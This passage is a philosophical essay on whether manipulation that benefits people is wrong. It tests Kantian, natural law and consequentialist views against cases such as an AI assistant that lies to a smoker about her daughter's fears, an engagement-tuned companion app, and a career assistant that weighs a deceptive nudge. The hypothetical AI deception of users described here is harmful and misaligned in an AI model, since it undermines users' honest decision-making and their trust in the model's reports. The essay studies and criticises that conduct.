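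An honest friend may also want very much for the smoker to quit and may argue for it all evening, but wanting something for another person doesn't impose it on her. If she is inclined to put off quitting until after a hard month at work, the friend can tell her that this is a mistake, but she will make the decision herself with the facts in front of her. The liar lies to make sure that she doesn't decide to wait. So the imposition comes from the method, and Renzo's reply depends on the claim that people are entitled to make such decisions on honest terms even when they would decide worse. Kantians treat that claim almost as a starting point. Renzo explains convincingly why the lie feels like a violation, but someone who cares only about how well the smoker's life goes could accept his whole description and still ask why it should matter.

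### Feelings

Kant's idea of a rational agent can seem cold. If respecting people means addressing them as pure reasoners, an assistant would have to stick to dry argument, and even the true remark that the smoker's daughter was a little worried would be suspect. The entry on manipulation treats this as a real problem with tying the account too closely to Kant. Much ordinary moral persuasion relies on feeling. For example, we ask people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do, and nobody thinks this is always manipulative.

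Kantians can keep their objection to manipulation without rejecting appeals to emotion. The consent test doesn't rule them out. If the assistant tells the mother that her daughter is worried, and is open about trying to move her, the mother can understand exactly what is going on and still be moved. Renzo's account also allows for feelings, since being upset about a child's real worry is one way of responding to a reason.

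The consent test now seems to allow too much, however. Janice knew her father was using guilt to make her give up her trip to New York, and she gave it up anyway, so his scheme did not depend on hiding anything. O'Neill might say that Janice couldn't have stopped him by refusing to listen, but that would also be true if he had spent the weekend giving her a sound argument. Renzo can give a better answer, which is that her father made her give his fear more weight than it deserved. To use that answer, Kantians need some account of how much weight a feeling deserves, such as Noggle's idea that emotions should fit the facts, because respect for rational agency does not provide one by itself.

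### Buss on choice and romance

Sarah Buss (2005) accepts that we often have a duty not to manipulate people, but thinks this duty has little to do with the value of autonomy. One of her arguments is that manipulators leave people's choices intact, since they need people to choose and only influence what they choose. On this view, the smoker weighed things up and made her own decision to quit. Buss also denies that autonomous people would rationally refuse to be manipulated. She argues that manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and are "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is falling in love, which involves much flattery, calculated absence and careful staging (the details are illustrative). People might not fall in love without some of this.

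Defenders of autonomy have replied that false beliefs make a person less able to achieve the ends she has chosen, and that this is a loss of autonomy of some kind even if she still makes choices. This reply works well when manipulation leads people away from their goals, but not for the smoker, whose false belief helped her quit after years of failing to.

Renzo's account gives Kantians a better answer. He agrees with Buss that the manipulated person keeps her capacity to choose, but he objects to how the manipulator uses it. On his view, the manipulator wrongs the smoker even if she ends the evening with as much autonomy as she started with, much as a houseguest wrongs you by reading your diary even if he puts it back where he found it.

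Defenders can say that the forms of manipulation an autonomous person would welcome in romance are not the wrongful ones. Courtship has features that might keep this reply from being ad hoc: both people usually know roughly what the other is doing, both can do it, and both are taking a risk. These conditions don't hold for a man whose companion app has selected its endearments by testing them on thousands of customers. Even so, Buss has shown that the claim "an autonomous person would object" has to be argued case by case, and that it may be false of a good deal of harmless charm.

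### Gibert on other rights

Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a distinct kind of wrong. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), she argues against what she calls the Reasoning View, that manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences someone's practical reasoning. She argues that this view gives the wrong method for constructing examples of wrongful manipulation, and that it rests on the mistaken idea that manipulation is wrong when and because it stops people from acting autonomously. She instead defends the Reductive View, that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right against interference. We sometimes call these rights "autonomy rights", but they are not rights to have one's autonomous action preserved.

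The Reductive View explains some cases easily. If people have a right not to be lied to about their own children, the assistant infringed it, and we don't need a theory of practical reasoning to say so. The view would also explain why emotional influence is often harmless, since most of it infringes no right.

Defenders of this view must identify a right that was infringed in every clearly wrongful case, and we must have some independent reason to believe in that right. Both demands appear in the entry on manipulation. They are easy to meet for lies. It is harder to say which right Janice's father infringed, since he is allowed to be afraid and to tell her so. If defenders answer that she had a right not to be influenced in that way, they are still appealing to the idea of manipulation to explain the wrong.

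This dispute matters less for the question of limits than it might seem, because a right not to be lied to protects the smoker whether or not the lie does her good. A rule based on that right would therefore still be a dignity-based limit. If Gibert is right, lawmakers should stop looking for a general definition of manipulation and list the particular rights that AI systems might infringe, though on Renzo's view such a list will always be incomplete.

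### Does dignity add anything to autonomy?

Most of the argument so far could have used the word "autonomy" without mentioning dignity. In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin went further and called dignity a useless concept in medical ethics, one that we could drop "without any loss of content". According to an essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, she thought that appeals to dignity were at best redundant and at worst slogans used in place of an argument. For example, she thought that when people talk about dignity at the end of life, they usually mean letting patients decide about their own treatment.

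One reply is that if respecting people's worth were the same as respecting their autonomy, there would be nothing undignified about a person freely selling himself into slavery. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* points out that only some libertarians would accept that. BioEdge (2026) reports an argument by the philosopher Linda Barclay that starts from hospital care, where staff may leave every decision to a patient and still treat the patient as a social inferior by being rude or condescending. *Dignity as recognition respect* argues that dignity can extend to people who are not agents, such as infants, against the view of Suzy Killmister, who ties dignity to the capacity to uphold one's own principles.

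The same dispute has reached AI ethics. Rueda and co-authors argued in 2025 that dignity is too vague for the field and that values such as autonomy and equality would serve it better. In *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025) compare dignity to socioeconomic status. Income, education and occupation all contribute to a person's status, but none can substitute for it, and they argue that autonomy likewise cannot substitute for dignity. They recommend that researchers define dignity precisely, use validated measures of it, and distinguish what designers do to show respect from whether users feel respected.

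That separation matters more for manipulation than their comparison does, because successful manipulation tends not to feel like an insult at the time. A survey of how respected users feel would not have identified the smoker's case, since the smoker did not know that anything disrespectful had happened. Researchers could detect such manipulation only by examining what the designers did.

In her case, Macklin is largely right about the word "dignity". Respect for her autonomy covers the Kantian objection, as long as it means respecting her choices and not just increasing her future self-control. Dignity adds a separate objection when a person has freely agreed to the treatment, as the paid participant in a dwarf-throwing contest has. It would also matter for the widower if he understood exactly how his companion worked and wanted it anyway. Someone who would still forbid the companion's endearments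 could not appeal to his autonomy and would have to argue from dignity alone.

### The friend who lies

The case of the woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return shows most clearly how strict the Kantian limit should be. Suppose her friend has an hour to dissuade her and has run out of honest arguments. He falsely tells her that her partner is already seeing someone else. She is hurt and stays away.

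If manipulation is absolutely wrong, the friend should not have said it, even if she would otherwise have gone back and been beaten. Kant's own position points this way, since he took the formula to allow no exceptions and notoriously held that lying is always wrong. Korsgaard writes in *The Right to Lie* that one of the great difficulties with Kant's moral philosophy is that it seems to leave us powerless against evil. Few people would tell the friend that he should have let her go back.

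If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, he may have done the right thing, but there is still a moral reason against manipulating her, so perhaps he should tell her the truth once she is safe. A weaker view is that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which disappears in a case like this. On that view, he would have had no moral reason to prefer an honest method even if one had been available. That seems wrong, and it is the best evidence that his manipulation was pro tanto wrong.

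The case is also a problem for anyone who thinks that manipulation is wrong only because it reduces autonomy. The woman had already decided to leave, and her friend helped her stick to her decision. Defenders of that view can deny that he did anything wrong. Or they can say that he reduced her autonomy for an evening but increased it over her lifetime, which explains both the regret and the verdict. Kantians can object without weighing these effects on her autonomy, because she could not have agreed to his lie and he used her jealousy to steer her.

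But Kantians who allow the lie have to give up part of Kant's view. Samuel Kerstein revises Kant's prohibition into a pro tanto principle that other moral reasons can outweigh, and Kleingeld points out how far this departs from a formula containing the word "never". The revision is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a person's worth can't be traded against anything. A Kantian could reply that the friend is weighing two demands of respect for the woman, being honest with her and protecting her from a man who beats her, and is not weighing her worth itself. This reply is more plausible in her case than in the smoker's, because his smoking did not violate anyone's dignity.

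Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, denies that manipulation is even pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He is probably right, given how much harmless behaviour he counts as manipulation. Kantians can accept this and object only to influence that its target could not knowingly agree to. That objection would not cover a magician's misdirection or a footballer's feint, since audiences and opponents take part knowing that someone will try to fool them.

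On the pro tanto reading, the lie to the smoker is worse than the lie to the woman, although both did good. The friend who lied to the woman had only an hour and had tried everything else, whereas the assistant that lied to the smoker had not tried honest persuasion and could have kept trying the next day. Developers are usually in the assistant's position, because they decide how a system will behave long before any particular conversation.

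## What does natural law say about influence for a good end?

Kantians explain why the lie to the smoker was an insult, but someone who cares only about how well her life goes can still ask why the insult matters. Natural law theorists answer that knowing the truth and being able to trust other people are parts of a good life, so the lie damaged part of her welfare. They also deny that her better health could justify the damage.

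### From basic goods to a moral rule

Natural law is the set of principles of reasonable action that hold for all human beings because of the nature they share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002), Thomas Aquinas thought that we can make sense of an action only if the person doing it is pursuing something good, and that people know by inclination what some of these goods are, such as life, procreation, knowledge, society and reasonable conduct. If a man says he is reading about volcanoes to learn how they work, we need no further reason, but if he says he is counting the bricks in a wall, we want to know why.

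Germain Grisez began revising Aquinas's theory in the 1960s, and Joseph Boyle and John Finnis developed the revision with him. Tollefsen, in *The New Natural Law Theory*, lists the goods they treat as basic: life (including health), knowledge, the experience of beauty, play and skilled work, friendship, marriage, a good relationship with God, and harmony among a person's feelings, judgements, choices and behaviour. Finnis's 1980 list also includes practical reasonableness, which is roughly the good of using your own intelligence to decide what to do and how to live. It is worth having for its own sake and also governs how a person should pursue the other goods.

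Pursuing a basic good doesn't make an action right. A robber may kill for money to spend on his children's education. Grisez therefore proposed a first principle of morality, that people should choose only what is compatible with wanting everyone to flourish in all the basic goods. He, Boyle and Finnis drew narrower rules from it, which forbid intentionally damaging a basic good, whether out of hostility to that good or enthusiasm for another. The danger in beneficial manipulation is enthusiasm. The people who built the smoker's assistant had nothing against honesty, but gave it up because they were so keen to improve her health.

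Without the word "intentionally", the rule would forbid almost everything, because every choice leaves some good unpursued and even a kind act can have bad effects. In this theory, people intend their goal and the means they choose to reach it, but not the side effects they merely foresee. A doctor may give a dying patient painkillers that will shorten her life, if he gives them to relieve pain. Similarly, an assistant may give the smoker accurate death rates although she will probably sleep badly afterwards, because the bad sleep is only a side effect. The false story about her daughter was intended, since it was the means chosen to influence her.

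### Goods without a common scale

Finnis argued in 1980 that destroying an instance of a basic good is always unreasonable because it rests on a mistake about what goods are like. Someone who destroys it for no further purpose wrongly treats it as worthless. Destroying it to obtain some other good makes sense only if the other good is worth more. Finnis held that this is never so because basic goods are incommensurable, meaning that no instance of one is worth more than, less than or exactly as much as an instance of another.

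Two options are incommensurable when each offers some good that the other lacks. A weekend with an old friend and a weekend learning to sail are incommensurable in this sense, so two sensible people can choose differently. By contrast, a twenty-pound note offers everything a ten-pound note does and more, so nobody choosing between them has a reason to take the ten. Tollefsen says that even different instances of the same good are generally incommensurable.

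If that is right, the welfare argument for lying to the smoker fails at the first step. The claim that she gained more than she lost assumes that extra years of life and a true understanding of her daughter can be added into one sum, which Finnis denies. Adding more years doesn't help, because they don't restore any of the understanding that the lie took away. She is clearly healthier, but "better off overall" has no clear meaning in her case.

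But the argument needs more than incommensurability. People often choose between incommensurable goods, such as sailing and friendship, without proving that one is worth more. The argument must therefore explain why damaging a good would require such proof when passing one up does not. Natural lawyers can reply that someone who passes up a good may still respect it, whereas someone who sets out to damage it has turned against it. That may well be true, but it is a separate claim about the attitude we owe to goods. Without it, the lack of a common scale shows only that we can't prove the lie right by pointing to the smoker's health, not that the lie was wrong.

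A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that even if human goods are incommensurable, this is hardly self-evident, and that a thing can have value in itself and still be damaged or compared with other things. Most people would say that a child's life matters more than an afternoon of chess. Natural lawyers can agree that you should leave the chessboard to save the child, but they have to explain this by what you owe the child, without comparing amounts of good.

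### Why a lie damages a good

Aquinas defined a lie by what the speaker believes. Coyle (2025), in *On the Ethics of Lying*, illustrates this with Nazis who come to a house where a Jewish family is hiding. If the householder says the family is in the basement while believing they are in the attic, he has lied, even if they have moved to the basement. In the Thomistic Institute's text of the *Summa Theologiae*, the desire to deceive completes a lie but is not what makes a statement a lie.

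Aquinas condemned lies because he held that words are by nature signs of thoughts, so using them to signify what you do not think is a misuse. He allowed no exception for lies that rescue someone from danger, but he did grade lies as mischievous, joking or "officious" (told to help somebody). The lie to the smoker is officious, so in his view it is still a sin, though a lesser one than a lie meant to harm her.

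The appeal to what words are for has an obvious weakness, since using something against its natural purpose isn't always wrong. Nobody objects to people who walk on their hands. Christopher Tollefsen's book *Lying and Christian Ethics* (2014) relies on basic goods instead. Its central argument, as reviewers for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and Public Discourse present it, goes roughly like this:

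1. To assert something is to present it as what you judge to be true.
2. A liar asserts what she judges to be false, so the self she shows to others contradicts the self that believes.
3. This damages her integrity, the inner harmony of her judgements, choices and actions.
4. It also damages sociality, the community between speaker and hearer. When someone speaks truthfully, two minds come to share a thought, and a liar rejects that union.
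5. Integrity and sociality are basic goods.
6. The damage is not a side effect. People can kill by accident, but nobody can accidentally assert what she believes to be false.
7. It is always wrong to damage a basic good intentionally, whatever good may come of it.
8. Lying is therefore always wrong.

The step about integrity is open to doubt. The Public Discourse reviewer considers kidney donors, whom we admire for deliberately giving up part of their bodily wholeness to save someone else. The reviewer answers that a donor with one kidney left is still healthy, whereas giving away one's heart would be different. But someone who tells one kind lie in ten years could likewise say that her integrity is still intact. Tollefsen's argument works only if every lie damages integrity in a way that losing one kidney does not damage health.

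Integrity is also the liar's own good, so it would be strange to tell the smoker that deceiving her was wrong because of its effect on the people who did it. The step about sociality fits her complaint better, because she was one of the two parties to the conversation and the lie spoiled it for her.

### Natural lawyers who allow some lies

The natural law tradition has never agreed on a complete ban on lying. Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, held that a false statement is a lie only if the hearer has a right to the truth. The first edition of the modern Catechism of the Catholic Church used a similar definition, but the revised edition does not. Saints including Clement of Alexandria and John Chrysostom defended false statements in some circumstances. Clem, a recent theologian, argues that a householder who lies to Nazis at the door about a family he is hiding commits a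 venial, or minor, sin, and that he cannot avoid sinning because his silence would betray the family. Proportionalists go further. They accept the natural law account of goods but weigh the good and bad in each case.

Most of these exceptions would not help the smoker's developers. A mother has as much right as anyone to the truth about her child's fears. The developers also did not have to choose between sins, since the assistant could have told the truth. Only the proportionalists might excuse them, because they reject the rule that forbids the trade-off.

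Coyle uses the case of lying to Nazis who are hunting people to test eight grounds for refusing to lie, seven philosophical and one theological. Several of the philosophical grounds are weaker than they look. A society of liars would have serious problems, but one in which everybody always told the truth might be terrible too, unless its members were also unusually kind. Lying damages trust in the liar, but it leaves language intact, because a lie convinces people only if it uses words in their ordinary sense. And a lie to the Nazis damages no community, because they have already destroyed any community between themselves and the people they hunt.

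Coyle finds that only one of the seven grounds seems to permit the lie. The householder owes the family protection as a matter of justice, and he does not owe the Nazis the truth. But he owes them charity, the love that Christians owe even to enemies, so the lie would be the least bad option but still not a good one. Coyle concludes that the lie would be a venial sin and that the householder should not tell it. Coyle considers the theological ground the strongest reason against telling it.

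The argument from community is weakest in the Nazi case and much stronger in the smoker's. She had confided in the assistant and believed what it told her, so lying to her could damage that trust. If other users learn that it makes things up for their own good, they have reason to doubt it even when it tells them the truth about their health.

### Manipulation without lies

Aquinas extended the argument from words to actions. In *Of Dissimulation And Hypocrisy*, part of the *Summa*, he calls dissimulation a lie told by outward deeds. A companion app that pauses before replying to look hurt could be a modern example.

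Natural lawyers disagree about whether it is wrong to mislead people with true statements. Tollefsen allows evasion, double meanings and selective truth-telling, especially when the hearer has no right to the truth. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks why these never violate integrity and sociality if lying always does, given how badly political advertisements can mislead by selecting facts. Coyle holds that misleading speech undermines sociability in exactly the same way as lying. Coyle's view is the better one for advice. When a gym's chatbot lists the benefits of joining but leaves out how many members give up, the customer forms a false impression that the gym intended, just as he would if the chatbot had lied.

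Extending the ban to pressure that deceives nobody extrapolates from the theory. Suppose an app keeps pestering a tired father until he buys his son a phone he had decided not to buy. The app's designers want him to act against his own judgement, because that is how they make the sale. Tollefsen lists harmony between judgement and choice as a basic good, and Finnis lists practical reasonableness. The designers are damaging both goods as a means to the sale, so the rule against intentional damage should forbid this pressure.

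That argument takes its premises from natural lawyers, but their argument about lying concerns harmony within the *speaker*. To apply to the father, it needs the further premise that damaging someone else's inner harmony is as wrong as damaging your own. This premise seems to follow from the theory, which holds that people should be open to the basic goods in all persons. The argument would still allow some appeals to feeling, since an honest appeal to the father's love for his son could bring his feelings and his judgement closer together.

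The smoker is a harder case for this extension. Before the lie, her choice to keep smoking already conflicted with her judgement that she should quit, and the lie brought the two into line. It also gave her a false belief and unwarranted guilt. Someone who could weigh these effects might conclude that she gained inner harmony overall, as well as health. A natural law theorist has to refuse to weigh them, on the ground that even two instances of the same good need not have a common measure.

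### Who lied to the smoker?

A lie is speech contrary to the speaker's mind, so the argument about integrity applies to the assistant only if it has beliefs and an inner life to divide. Even if it has neither, its developers have both. They chose to get people to quit by having the assistant tell them things that nobody had grounds to believe. On Aquinas's broad view of signs, building such a system is itself a way of deceiving, so the rule forbids what the developers did, however much good it achieved.

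The theory applies less strictly to the companion app that learned by trial and error to tell users it was worried sick. If nobody at the company intended those messages to mislead, the damage to users' understanding is a side effect. Natural lawyers think accepting a side effect can still be wrong, since it can be unfair to let others bear it, but this is a judgement about fairness in the circumstances rather than an absolute ban. A company could therefore escape the strictest part of the theory more easily than the rest by letting its software choose the tactics.

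The rule against lying is severe for human friends. On Tollefsen's view, a man who lies to keep a friend from returning to her abusive partner does wrong, although he could rightly use force to protect her if the partner attacked. Coyle admits that many people find a similar result bizarre in the Nazi case, where the householder may kill but not lie. The rule is less harsh than it sounds, because an act can always be wrong without being gravely wrong. Someone who accepts the rule can say that the man should not have lied but that his fault was small.

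### How this differs from Kant

Kantians think respect for the smoker limits what others may do for the sake of her welfare, so the two can conflict. Natural law theorists see no such conflict because they count truth, friendship and sound choice as parts of her flourishing, so deceiving her both disrespects and harms her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Aquinas between utilitarians and Kantians because he agrees with utilitarians that right and wrong depend on what is good, and with Kantians that some acts are wrong however good their consequences.

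A natural law limit on manipulation is therefore an unusual dignity-based limit. It forbids lying to the smoker even if the lie makes her healthier and happier, but it does so because the lie harms one part of her welfare.

The two schools also treat consent differently. If the smoker had asked the assistant in advance to frighten her with invented stories, a Kantian whose test is whether she could agree to the method might not object. Tollefsen's argument does not depend on her agreement. He would have to ask whether the stories were still assertions or had become, like an actor's lines, part of a performance that both sides understood.

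### The Vatican on AI

Two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), one of two recent Catholic Church documents that address AI. It holds that an AI system's goals and the means it uses to reach them both matter morally, that both must respect human dignity, and that nobody may violate dignity for the sake of efficiency. It quotes the phrase "the manipulation of consciences" to warn of what a few powerful companies could use AI for, but it also says that AI can serve dignity by helping people understand complex ideas.

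The Vatican's firmest statement on companionship is that misrepresenting AI as a person "should always be avoided", and that doing so to defraud is a grave wrong. It also calls it immoral to use AI to deceive people in education or in personal relationships, including sexual ones. The widower knows that his companion is a program, so nobody has passed it off as a human being. But the Vatican also maintains that no AI can genuinely feel empathy, and a message from the program saying it missed him suggests that it has feelings of that kind.

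The departments think AI can contribute to a full life if it helps lonely people form real connections with others, but they fear that if it replaces relationships with God and other people, it will substitute "a lifeless image" for them. By that standard, an improvement in the widower's mood would not be enough, because one would also have to know whether he still sees his friends.

Pope Leo XIV then addressed the subject himself in an encyclical, a papal letter that carries more authority than a note from Vatican departments. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with the condition of industrial workers. The date suggests that he sees AI as a social question of similar importance.

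### Reason and faith

Some of these claims depend on faith. In *Antiqua et Nova*, human dignity comes from being created in the image of God, so people keep it even when they are unconscious or too ill to use their abilities. Someone who does not believe in God cannot accept that foundation but may have other reasons to object to deceptive machines.

Tollefsen's case against lying also has a secular part and a religious part. A reader doesn't have to be religious to accept that lies damage integrity and community, but does need religious belief to accept his further claim that lying damages a person's relationship with God, who is Truth. Coyle finds the theological ground the strongest of the eight, so a secular reader who accepts everything else in that review has a weaker case for a ban without exceptions. Thinking Faith (2022) notes that even the Jesuit philosopher Francisco Suárez, who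 accepted the ban, thought that not everyone could immediately grasp that lying is never justified.

The theory as a whole depends less on religion. Aquinas thought of natural law as a share in God's plan for creation, but also thought everyone has a basic knowledge of it by nature. Modern philosophers such as Philippa Foot have defended versions that don't rely on God.

### Whose list of goods?

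A government that based its rules for AI on Finnis's list would have to justify that list to its citizens. Natural lawyers disagree about what belongs on it. Some count marriage as a basic good, while others think its value comes from goods such as friendship, and critics dispute whether religion should be included. Most natural lawyers' lists leave out pleasure, so the widower's improved mood would not count as a basic good, which many people would find absurd. Natural lawyers also cannot derive the list from human inclinations alone, because people seek power and prestige, which are not on it.

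One reply is that a rule against deception doesn't need the whole list of basic goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects lists from Aquinas to the present, and all of them include some form of knowledge or understanding and some form of friendship or social life. People who disagree about marriage and religion can agree on those two goods.

Finnis, Grisez and Boyle can also reply that the state should not enforce the whole of morality. In their view, it should secure the conditions in which people can pursue basic goods for themselves. This includes protecting them from predatory neighbours and helping those who are unusually dependent on others. Such a state need not punish every well-meant lie, but it could stop a company from exploiting lonely customers.

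These replies make a rule against manipulative AI easier to defend in public, but they do not justify making the rule absolute. A citizen can agree that truth and friendship are basic goods and still think that twenty more years of life are worth one lie. To prove her wrong, natural law theorists need the claim that basic goods are incommensurable and the rule against intentionally damaging them. People disagree about these at least as much as they disagree about which goods are basic.

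## Can consequentialists object to manipulation that makes people better off?

Consequentialists, unlike natural law theorists, weigh the smoker's extra years of life against her false belief. On the simplest consequentialist view, the assistant said the right thing if her years of good health outweigh one terrible evening and a mistaken idea of her daughter's feelings, and if nobody else ended up worse off.

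In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) imagines a manipulator who cares only about the people he manipulates, knows everything he needs to know and never makes a mistake. Sunstein thinks welfarists, who judge everything by how well people's lives go, should celebrate such a person. His main qualification is that people may well dislike being manipulated if they realise it is happening, and their dislike is a harm. Hiding the manipulation prevents that harm only until they find out.

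In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein recalls that his mother told his father the doctors had found nothing serious, when he had a brain tumour and about a year to live. Sunstein doesn't know whether she was wrong to lie. On the simple view, the answer depends only on whether the lie made things go better for his father and everyone else it affected.

A consequentialist who wants to limit beneficial manipulation therefore has to point to effects that the simple view overlooks, or to the difference between judging an act afterwards and choosing it beforehand. We know the smoker benefited because the example stipulates it, but an assistant choosing its words can't be sure that the user will benefit.

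### Who knows what is good for you

The classic argument from ignorance comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, never just for his own good. One of his reasons was that ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about their own lives. Outsiders must rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true of most people but not of the person in question. The economist Friedrich Hayek later based much of his case for liberty on the claim that planners know little of what individuals know.

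Mill and Hayek worried mainly about coercion. Sunstein applies their argument to manipulation, which also overrides the judgement of the person who knows most about the choice. He is also suspicious of manipulators' motives, because someone with good grounds for thinking that a choice would benefit you could tell you what they are. Someone who manipulates you instead may well be after something for himself, and Sunstein compares that sort of manipulator to a thief.

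He allows exceptions when time is too short for persuasion, when the target is a child or very ill, or when frightening pictures on cigarette packets may save lives that plain facts would not. He therefore treats the norm against manipulation as a rule of thumb, which usually works but can fail badly when the manipulator is both well informed and well meaning. The developers of the smoker's assistant would say that they were both, and that plain facts had not persuaded her in twenty years.

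Outsiders aren't always as ignorant of a person's interests as Mill supposes. A book review from the Independent Institute disputes Mark White's claim that only we can know that our choices are bad, on the grounds that friends and relatives may have a fair idea of a person's interests even if those interests are purely subjective. The strength of Mill's argument thus depends on how much the would-be manipulator knows and how bad a mistake would be.

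### A threshold for manipulation

An invented example puts numbers on this. A hospital nurse tells a career assistant that she can't decide whether to apply for a job as ward manager. The assistant predicts that she would be happier as a manager. It could get her to apply by telling her, falsely, that a colleague she dislikes is about to. Suppose that the trick is certain to work and that she would get the job. Welfare comes in arbitrary units:

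- q is the probability that the assistant is right about what is good for her.
- B is the benefit to her if it is right, say 10.
- H is the harm to her if it is wrong, say 20, because she would lose work she loves and could not easily go back to it.
- T is a side cost that arises either way, say 1. It includes the chance that she discovers the lie and stops trusting sound advice.

The expected change in welfare is qB − (1 − q)H − T. Manipulation raises expected welfare when this is above zero, which means when

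q > (H + T) / (B + H)

With these numbers, q must exceed 21/30, or 0.70. A colleague with a 60 per cent chance of being right would leave her 3 units worse off on average, even if he meant well, while an AI with a 90 per cent chance would leave her 6 units better off.

The threshold depends a good deal on the stakes. If a mistake harmed her by only 5 units, any q above 0.40 would be enough. If the side harm were as large as the benefit, the threshold would be 1, and even an infallible manipulator would leave her no better off.

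So far the alternative to lying has been saying nothing, but the assistant could also give honest advice. Suppose the nurse would follow good advice 80 per cent of the time and bad advice only 25 per cent of the time, because she knows things about herself that the assistant doesn't and can often tell when a suggestion doesn't suit her. Suppose also that honest advice has no harmful side effects.

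| Probability that the assistant is right | Expected gain from manipulation | Expected gain from honest advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −3.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.70 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.90 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.99 | 8.7 | 7.9 |

Manipulation now does better than honest advice only when q is above about 0.94. Honest advice sometimes fails to persuade her when it should, but it also fails in most cases where the assistant is wrong, because she can check the advice against what she knows. The lie prevents that check. This is a better argument than Mill's alone because it only requires her to know something the assistant doesn't, even if the assistant knows more overall.

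With some other numbers, manipulation would be the better choice. An addicted smoker may rarely manage to follow good advice, and an assistant can be almost certain that quitting is good for her. The argument from ignorance is therefore weakest in her case.

### From nudges to machines that know their users

Mill's confidence in ordinary choosers was already in doubt before chatbots. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, says that it has taken "a real battering" from research on how people decide. People put things off, overlook costs that aren't in front of them and are too optimistic about risks. Choosing well also requires predicting how you will feel, which takes more than knowing how you feel now.

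The economist Douglas Bernheim tries to preserve part of Mill's view by separating what people want from their beliefs about how to get it. In his example, Norma prefers apples to pears but picks the wrong box and ends up with a pear. An outsider can correct her mistake about the boxes without claiming to know better than she does which fruit she likes. Sunstein calls such help means paternalism and compares it to a satnav, which leaves the destination to the driver. The smoker resembles Norma because she wanted to quit and kept failing, but the nurse is a different case because she isn't sure what she wants.

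Nudges put means paternalism into practice. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularised the term for subtle, non-coercive influences deliberately designed to help people choose better. An employer might enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out, or a cafeteria manager might put the healthy food at eye level. Critics asked whether this was just manipulation for a good cause, so the argument about nudges was an early version of the one about AI. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asked what happens to our self-respect as choosers when others steer so many of our choices towards what they think is best for us, a question that remains even if they are right and we end up better off.

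Defenders of nudges often reply that some influence on people's choices is unavoidable, because something has to be at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation compares this to a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle you to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. A better defence, from Sunstein, is that people reject defaults they dislike when opting out is easy.

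The welfarist objection to nudges is that they are poorly targeted. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, cites evidence that calorie labels have more effect on people with good self-control than on people without it, who may just feel ashamed. A nudge that improves choices on average can therefore still lower welfare. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, accepts that the welfarist case for a mandate or ban is stronger when nearly everyone is making the same mistake. A consequentialist might even prefer banning a choice to tricking people out of it, since a ban is open and gives nobody a reason to doubt what an assistant tells them.

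Sunstein's remedy for bluntness is the "choice engine", a system that recommends options to suit each person's situation and weaknesses. It could recommend a job to the nurse and leave her to decide. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that such systems could respect people's dignity and freedom while making them better off. He also warns that self-interested or badly informed operators could exploit the same weaknesses.

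A choice engine can make its case openly, so it doesn't have to manipulate anyone. But the knowledge that makes it useful also raises q. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents a system that infers people's motivations from their interactions. The paper warns of paternalism, noting that AI output often sounds authoritative when it rests on subjective judgement, and suggests letting users edit what the system proposes.

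As systems like this improve, the nurse's assistant could pass 0.70 and eventually 0.94. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critique of Sunstein, argues that if the case for free choice rests on the chooser knowing best, it weakens as AI comes to know better. Anyone who objects to beneficial manipulation only because the manipulator knows too little would then have to drop the objection.

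### Motives, scale and who checks the odds

One reply is that a company can know what is good for the nurse and use that knowledge to sell her a management course she doesn't need. According to *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), manipulation is a problem because the designers' objectives displace the interests that users would have on reflection. This can happen before any conversation, when designers set a system to maximise engagement or compliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which products optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence.

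Bad incentives make manipulation less likely to help users, even when the system usually knows what is good for them. Suppose a system is right about its users' good 95 per cent of the time but acts on what it knows in only 70 per cent of cases, and otherwise does harm. Its effective q is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67, which is below even the lower threshold. This is a strong objection to manipulation by firms that profit from people's attention, but it gives no reason to stop a charity that tells the smoker the same false story and earns nothing from her.

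A second worry is scale, but manipulating more people does not by itself turn an average gain into a loss. A friend who is right 90 per cent of the time may mislead one nurse, whereas a system with the same accuracy that manipulates ten million people harms a million of them. It also helps the other nine million, so on the numbers above the average gain is still 6 units per person.

Scale also matters because a single system may make the same mistake with every user of a certain kind, such as pushing shy people into jobs they will hate, whereas different friends make different mistakes. Consequentialists who give extra weight to the worst off will object if the errors keep harming the same group. And when people choose for themselves, they make different choices, so everybody can see how each one turns out. If one system steers them all in the same direction, a mistake may go unnoticed for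 years.

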